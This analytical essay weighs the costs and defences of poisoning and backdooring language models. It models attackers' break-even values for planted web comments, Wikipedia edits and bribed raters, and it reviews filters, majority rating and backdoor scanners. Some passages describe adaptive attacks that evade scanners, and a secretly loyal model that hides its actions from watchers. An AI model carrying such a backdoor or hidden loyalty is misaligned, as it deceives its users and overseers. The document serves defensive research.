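Assuming the same chance of success at every step can also make the attack look harder than it is. An insider who controls training might have a 90% chance at each of the first three steps and 50% at each of the rest. The overall chance would then be 4.6%, nearly six times the 0.8% for an outsider. However, insiders face a larger penalty, as the ByteDance case showed.

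### Objections to a large expected gain

Training a model to be loyal to an attacker is harder than training it to respond to a trigger. Most backdoors in published experiments connect a phrase to one fixed response. A loyal model has to recognise, in situations its trainer never foresaw, which action would help the attacker and whether anyone is watching. Teaching this might need a wide range of examples, which would make the poisoning easier to detect, but a more capable model may generalise from fewer of them. Nobody has measured how many examples it would take, so the 250-document result is not a reliable guide to the number.

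Testing may expose the behaviour, depending on what triggers it. Matsuoka points out that a trigger can be a combination of ordinary subjects, a particular tool or something that builds up over several exchanges, and that no developer can try every combination. Tests in a chat window also can't show how a model will behave once it has access to email and files. But a secretly loyal model has to act to be useful, and each act may leave evidence. If each act carries a 1% risk of exposure, the chance of discovery reaches 63% after 100 acts. The attacker therefore has to use the model rarely, which lowers V.

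An attacker who plants a backdoor may not keep control of it, because a rival who discovers the trigger could also use it. A state that poisons a model used worldwide also exposes its own companies and ministries.

The objection that reduces V most is that such attackers have other ways to get what they want. If a state values a network's secrets at $1 billion but can almost certainly steal them by ordinary hacking for $20 million, a poisoned model that delivers the same secrets saves it at most $20 million. The full $1 billion counts only if no other method would work. Similarly, the head of an AI company may find it easier to keep a powerful model for private use than to hide a loyalty in one that thousands of people examine.

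### Combining expert estimates

When nobody has observed the whole attack, risk analysts can estimate p, its chance of success, from its steps. They ask several experts for the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, and for a range around each answer. They may give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. A computer then picks a value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a spread of possible values for p, which shows how uncertain the experts are.

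The method makes disagreements visible, but it can't settle them. Suppose three experts put the overall chance of success at 0.1%, 1% and 20%.

| Way of combining the three answers | Combined p | pV if V is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | $10 million |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 1.3% | $13 million |
| Ordinary average | 7% | $70 million |

The 20% estimate accounts for 95% of the arithmetic mean. The expert who gave it may know something the others don't, or may be wrong, and there is no record of past attacks to check it against. Test questions about ordinary cybercrime would show which experts estimate carefully, but wouldn't measure their understanding of secret loyalties.

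### A small chance of a very large gain

Suppose success is worth $10 billion to a state, the attack costs $1 million, and there is a 10% chance of a $40 million penalty. The total expected cost is then $5 million.

| Chance of success (p) | pV | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 million | −$4 million |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $5 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $95 million |
| 10% | $1 billion | $995 million |

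At a 1% chance of success, doubling the cost of the attack lowers the gain only from $95 million to $94 million, while a tenfold error in p changes it by $90 million or more. An error in V matters just as much, but the state has some idea of what success is worth to it and very little idea of p. For this kind of attacker, it is more useful to calculate a break-even chance than a break-even value:

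p* = (C + qL)/V

Here the break-even probability p* is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. People can't reliably tell a chance of 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 20,000 by intuition, but at 1 in 20,000 the attacker would lose $4.5 million on average. Testing the whole attack would not help much either, because researchers would need to see about 6,000 independent attempts all fail before they could be 95% confident that p was below 1 in 2,000. They can learn more by testing the steps separately, especially the least certain ones.

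If V is $1 trillion, p* falls to 1 in 200,000, and almost any scheme seems worth trying. That applies equally to other unlikely ways of winning the same prize, so a large V isn't by itself a reason to choose poisoning. Suppose the state could instead recruit an official, at a total expected cost of $8 million, with a 0.2% chance of the same $10 billion result. Recruitment would then gain $12 million on average, compared with $5 million for poisoning with a 0.1% chance, and a larger V would widen the difference. A state that can afford only one of them should recruit the official, but one that can afford both may do both, because when each method will probably fail, the second adds nearly its full chance of success.

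## Defences measured by what they cost the attacker

A developer can change most of what goes into an attacker's break-even value, V* = (C + qL)/p, but not how much a state or a seller wants a poisoned model. The web-comment attack, which spends $630 on 6,300 comments to get 250 documents into a training set, has a V* of $1,260 with an even chance of success and no penalty. A defence that doubles the cost or halves the chance of success raises V* to $2,520, which would deter some sellers but not a state with $10 billion at stake. Each defence also has drawbacks for the developer, usually expense, the loss of good data or the rejection of honest contributors.

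### Keeping poison out of the data

Six image collections now publish hashes, the fingerprints that let users reject altered images. An attacker gains nothing by buying an expired web domain if users check the hashes, so Carlini and colleagues added a check to the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their test domains. Users have to switch it on. Two older collections of faces already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

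Checking hashes also throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in a collection first downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many sites had probably just resized or recompressed their images. Requiring a match discards 62% of the available images to stop an attack that nobody has been seen to carry out. Looser fingerprints would still match resized images, but attackers can design images that pass them.

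An attacker can poison Wikipedia's official copies by predicting roughly when the copying program will reach an article and editing it just before then. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, Carlini and colleagues estimate that 89.5% of articles would be safe from a malicious edit. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors would then catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% in a five-minute window. The attacker would need five times as many edits to get the same number into the released copy, but users would get data a day older. Both defences are weaker for rarely visited articles and small languages, and against someone who uses several accounts to restore a deleted edit.

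The filters that Graf and colleagues tested on web comments screen for low-quality text, not poison. Rules on length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages with planted comments. A check for English then passed 40.4% of those pages, and a quality score passed 47.1% of the pages that remained. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because each comment was on a different page. Even a filter that compared individual comments would only force the attacker to reword them. At $1 per million tokens, rewriting 6,300 short comments with a language model would cost about 30 cents.

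Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare successive crawls to find newly added text. Stripping out comments would block this attack completely but would also remove useful discussions. Website owners could also help. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages on which the researchers found comments, so a change to its default settings could reach much of the web. If an account cost $1 and allowed ten comments, the attack would cost $1,260 instead of $630.

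Filters for poisoned data have had mixed results. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter for spoken commands that removed over 98% of the poison in most tests and never removed more than 8% of the good data. The attack needed only a few dozen poisoned recordings to work, so an attacker could submit 50 times as many to get past the filter. A filter that removed 98% of poisoned web comments would raise V* from $1,260 to $63,000. But a training set of 10 trillion tokens has 10 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. At an 8% false-alarm rate, the developer would discard 800 million good documents to remove 245 of 250 poisoned ones.

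Fluent text is harder to filter. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones, and most found none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, a measure that combines missed poison and false alarms. Each filter flagged about 2% of the examples, so the best one caught roughly 38 of the 100. An attacker would need to submit only about 60% more poisoned examples to make up for the loss. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports that poisoning can survive data filters, in tests that included a defender who knew the attacker's method and target. For captioned images, *TraceGuard* (2026) had better results across 19 attack configurations, but it also removes examples from collections that contain no poison, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem.

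### Why limits by share do little

A developer might limit the share of training data from a risky source. Suppose comments may make up at most 0.05% of a 10-trillion-token training set, or 5 billion tokens. An attack that needs 0.1% of all tokens then can't succeed through comments. But *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes an attack that succeeded with 250 documents, which contain only 420,000 tokens. The limit leaves room for almost 12,000 such attacks.

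The limit still helps if the developer has to discard comments to meet it. If the developer keeps one comment in ten at random, the attacker has to post ten times as many, and V* rises from $1,260 to $12,600. A limit on each website does less because an attacker can use more websites. The Pravda network's articles might make up 0.018% of a training set, but that is only about 0.00012% for each of its 150 sites. Even with a limit of ten documents per site, an attacker would need just 25 sites, which would cost $250 at $10 per domain. Limiting documents from each owner would work better if the developer could tell who owns each site.

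### Making false labels harder to teach

For preference labels, a developer can have several people rate each comparison and take the majority. An attacker then needs two of three raters, or three of five. If the developer assigns raters at random and a share f of them have taken bribes, the chance of a corrupt majority is

three raters: 3f² − 2f³

five raters: 10f³ − 15f⁴ + 6f⁵

Rando and Tramèr's backdoor needed about 5% of the final labels to be false. With one rating per comparison, the attacker has to bribe 5% of the raters. If a majority vote decides each label, this rises to 13.5% with three ratings and 19% with five, assuming honest raters always reject the false answer.

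The next table applies this to 200 raters who share 42,500 comparisons at 25 cents per rating. As before, each bribe costs $1,500, and each person approached has a 5% chance of reporting the offer. If anyone reports it, the attack ends, but the attacker has already paid the bribes. Otherwise the attack has a 10% chance of success.

| Ratings per comparison | Raters to bribe | Total bribes | Chance that someone reports it | Break-even value | Developer's labelling bill |
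|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $15,000 | 40% | $250,000 | $10,600 |
| 3 | 27 | $40,500 | 75% | $1.6 million | $31,900 |
| 5 | 38 | $57,000 | 86% | $4.0 million | $53,100 |

Tripling the number of ratings raises the break-even value more than sixfold, because the attacker pays 2.7 times as much in bribes and the chance that nobody reports the offer falls from 60% to 25%. An insider who can edit the database can change the majority labels directly, without bribing anyone.

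Random assignment is essential because bribed raters who can choose their tasks can coordinate to label the same comparisons. With three ratings per comparison, the attacker would then need to bribe only seven raters, compared with ten when each comparison gets one rating, because each rater labels three times as many comparisons.

Extra ratings also help less on matters of taste. Suppose each honest rater has a 25% chance of preferring the answer the attacker wants. With three honest raters, the majority will choose it 16% of the time. If one of the three has taken a bribe, that rises to 44%. So a seller who wants slightly more praise for a product doesn't need to bribe most of the raters, unlike someone who wants them to approve plainly harmful answers.

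Test questions with known answers mostly raise q, the chance of being caught. Suppose honest raters get 10% of them wrong, while a dishonest rater who falsifies one label in five gets 26% wrong. If the developer asks each rater 50 test questions and dismisses anyone with ten or more mistakes, it will dismiss 87% of the dishonest raters and 2.5% of the honest ones. In the earlier example of a rater with $7,500 of future work to lose, raising q from 20% to 87% increases V* from $16,500 to about $67,000. With 200 raters, the developer would wrongly dismiss about five honest people.

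This assumes that the rater can't recognise the tests. A rater who falsifies only comparisons that contain a secret word or mention one brand can answer everything else honestly and pass. To catch this, the developer would have to include test questions containing that word or brand without knowing what it is.

A developer can limit each account's influence on the ratings collected from ordinary users. Planting the false claims in Hillel and colleagues' experiment took 200 ratings. With a limit of five ratings per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts, which would cost $40 at $1 each. As on leaderboards, such a limit gives little protection unless accounts are expensive.

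### Scanning finished models

If poisoned data gets through, the developer can still check the model for a backdoor before releasing it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that exploits poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. It collects phrases that recur in the output, then tests whether any sharply changes the model's behaviour.

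The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although with so few tests the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Two rival scanners did worse than their makers had claimed. If the 88% detection rate applied to the gibberish backdoor in the web-comment example, V* would rise from $1,260 to about $10,300. That estimate is optimistic, because Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors through fine-tuning, and a commercial model may not memorise 250 poisoned documents among 10 trillion tokens as well as their models memorised the fine-tuning data.

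A trigger that is a subject instead of a phrase may also escape the Microsoft scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responded to users who sounded obsessed with a fictional series. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output was related to the backdoor. They tested the idea behind the scanner, not the whole procedure, but a scanner can't find a trigger that almost never appears in the model's output.

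Another method examines the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the original and looks for a word to which the changes respond unusually strongly. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top result out of 49,152 possible tokens was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in models with fewer than 500 million parameters. It also flagged two of six clean models trained with different settings, until Khilar corrected for the overall size of the changes.

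Khilar then attacked the method in two ways. The first attack left the early layers untrained, filled them with random noise and put the backdoor in later layers. The second trained the model to keep the scanner's score low. Both reduced detection to zero, and their backdoors worked as well as before. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which also reads weights, assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt and leaves attackers who do as an open problem.

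By contrast, attackers who trained backdoored models to evade *SpecGuard* (2026) either remained easy to detect or lost much of their success rate. SpecGuard uses a method for speeding up language models, in which a small model proposes words and a large one accepts or rejects them. A trigger makes the large model's behaviour differ from the small one's, so it rejects more of the proposals. Evasion was probably harder because SpecGuard relies on the behaviour the attacker wants, while Khilar's method relies on a side effect of training. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also reports detecting a model trained to fool detectors that monitor its internal activity.

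All of these adaptive attackers controlled the training process, as an insider or someone who uploads a poisoned model would. A person who posts comments on the web can't choose which layers a developer trains or add a penalty to the training. Scanners may therefore work better against outsiders than they did in the adaptive tests, though an outsider can still choose a trigger that scanners handle badly.

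Detectors that run while people use a model must raise very few false alarms. *LoRAScan* (2026) rejected 98.49% of 12,475 prompts containing triggers and accepted 96.59% of an equal number of clean ones. At a million clean prompts a day, it would wrongly reject about 34,000. Anthropic earlier reported simple detectors that almost perfectly separated its own test models' harmful behaviour from their normal behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such detectors need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a defender usually doesn't have.

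The broadest assessment comes from a research programme that IARPA, a US intelligence agency, started in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that inspecting a model's weights works best on small models and much less well on large, complex ones. Searching for the trigger was arguably more successful, but needs far more computing power. They also found that models can pick up similar weaknesses by accident, for example by associating cows with grass, so finding a real weakness doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

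### Cleaning a model and delaying new data

Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing is left. The best method in *BackFlush* (2026), however, cut the success rate of several kinds of trigger from at least 95% to under 1% without making the models' text noticeably worse. This result is compatible with their view, since removing the backdoors that researchers planted doesn't show that a model has no others.

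A developer who doesn't know the trigger can keep training on clean data and hope that the backdoor fades. This worked for some of the backdoors described earlier but not others. Retraining from scratch without the suspect data is more reliable, but for a large model it is so expensive that a developer would need good evidence first. Cleaning a model after release mainly shortens how long the attacker benefits. If a seller expects five months of extra sales and the developer repairs the model after one, V falls by four-fifths.

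Waiting before training on new feedback gives a developer more time to spot false ratings. If the developer has a 20% chance of finding them each month, a three-month wait leaves the attacker with a 51% chance of escaping detection, which nearly doubles V*. The wait would slow a chatbot's improvement, but it would do much more harm to a spam filter, because spammers change their messages constantly and three-month-old reports are of little use.

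### Raising the chance and cost of punishment

Records of where each piece of data came from raise q by giving investigators an account, a date and a contract. They also make cleaning easier, because a developer who finds one poisoned document can remove everything else from the same source. Identity checks connect the account to a person, and a contract gives the developer a claim against that person. These measures also take up honest contributors' time and reduce their privacy, and some people will refuse to give a passport number to rate chatbot answers.

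Suppose an attack costs $1,000 and has a 10% chance of success. For a contractor who has a 50% chance of being caught and would face a $20,000 penalty, V* is $110,000. For an anonymous commenter with a 1% chance of facing the same penalty, it is $12,000. A foreign company may be easy to identify but impossible to punish. If it has a 50% chance of being caught and would lose only $500 worth of accounts, its V* is $12,500. French investigators traced the Pravda network to a company in Crimea, and sanctions have not stopped the Social Design Agency from planning new campaigns. Penalties also fail against people who can't pay, since a rater with $2,000 in savings can't lose $1.1 million in a lawsuit.

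A deposit avoids these problems because the attacker pays it in advance. It would suit decentralised training, in which strangers' computers do part of the work. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied a form of this training in which each computer writes answers to maths or programming problems and all of them train on the pooled answers. Each answer gets one score, mainly for a correct result in the right format, and training makes every word of a high-scoring answer more likely. An attacker can therefore teach the other models a false or irrelevant sentence by adding it to a correct solution.

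When attackers supplied a quarter of the answers, honest models learned within about 40 rounds of training to insert a meaningless phrase almost every time. More than half of their programs came to include the attacker's code. Blagoev and colleagues tried two checks. One rejects text that the receiving computer's own copy of the model would be very unlikely to write, and the other has a language model judge each answer. The checks stopped every attack except one that made answers needlessly long, which only a limit on length could prevent.

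They didn't test deposits, but their results suggest where deposits would work. Suppose an undetected attack is worth $10,000, the check catches 95% of attacks and the attacker's other costs are negligible. A deposit of about $530, forfeited if the attack is caught, removes the expected gain. If the check catches only 5%, as it might with overlong answers, the deposit has to be $190,000. Honest participants also lose their deposits when the check wrongly flags them. If that happens 1% of the time, the smaller deposit costs them about $5 per check on average and the larger one $1,900, and few people would take part at the higher figure.

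### Lowering the value of success

A company that uses a model can limit what an attacker gains even if the model is poisoned. Take the fraudster who wants a lender's model to approve a $1 million loan. If a person reviews every loan above $100,000 and catches 90% of the bad ones, the fraudster can expect at most $100,000, whether they try for the large loan or one just below the limit. If the lender reviews 500 loans a year at $200 each, the reviews cost $100,000 a year and save $900,000 per attack, so they are worthwhile if such an attack would otherwise succeed more than once every nine years. The saving is smaller if the reviewer tends to trust the model.

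Asking a second model is cheaper, but how much it helps depends on whether the two models share training data. If a $630 attack has a 10% chance of poisoning one model, V* is $6,300. If the second model was trained on separate data, the attacker must pay for two attacks and has a 1% chance that both succeed, so V* rises to $126,000. But models from different companies may offer much less protection than they seem to, because developers often train on the same web pages. If one set of planted comments reaches both models, and the second is poisoned 80% of the time when the first is, V* rises only to about $7,900.

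Checks on outputs work best when a bad answer looks bad. Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, to count flaws in the code their models wrote. A company could run such a program on all AI-written code before using it, whatever caused the flaws. But a recommendation for a mediocre product looks like any other, so to find steering, a developer would have to compare successive models across many brands. At 600 questions per brand for each of two versions, checking 10,000 brands takes 12 million answers, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 500 brands.

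### What developers disclose

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends several layers of defence: securing the systems that build and deploy a model, testing it, monitoring it in use and fixing problems quickly. Microsoft also scans widely used models in its catalogue for ordinary malicious software, which is a different threat from poisoned weights. The backdoor scanner is one part of the wider defence, and Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response. It needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send questions to a commercial model can't use it.

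Microsoft doesn't say how many models it has scanned for backdoors or how many it has found. OpenAI and Anthropic don't say in their 2026 training data summaries how much planted text their filters would stop. This secrecy makes it harder for attackers to prepare, but it also prevents outsiders from calculating V* for the models that most people use.

### Displacement

An attacker with several ways to get the same result will use the one with the best return, so a defence against one method may only make the attacker switch to another. Suppose the break-even value is $1,260 for web comments, $3,000 for Wikipedia edits and $5,000 for a network of new websites. A filter that makes comments 50 times as expensive raises their break-even value to $63,000, but the attacker can switch to Wikipedia edits, which break even at $3,000. The developer has made the attack only 2.4 times as expensive, and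 a much weaker comment filter would have achieved the same.

Defending every route into the training data may push sellers towards retrieval manipulation, which took Germain 20 minutes. Developers may still prefer that outcome, because they can block a planted page without retraining the model. A state that wants a hidden backdoor has fewer similar alternatives, although it could bribe an employee or steal the information it wants. Nobody seems to have measured how often attackers on AI systems switch methods when one is blocked.

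Defences can also move attacks to other victims. Graf and colleagues expect languages with little text online to be easier to poison, because the same number of planted comments makes up a larger share of the training data. They also point out that developers who publish their data and filters are easier to study. An attacker can test text against a published filter and post only what passes, but has to guess what a private filter would let through. Graf and colleagues relied on the same openness to measure how many planted comments get through.
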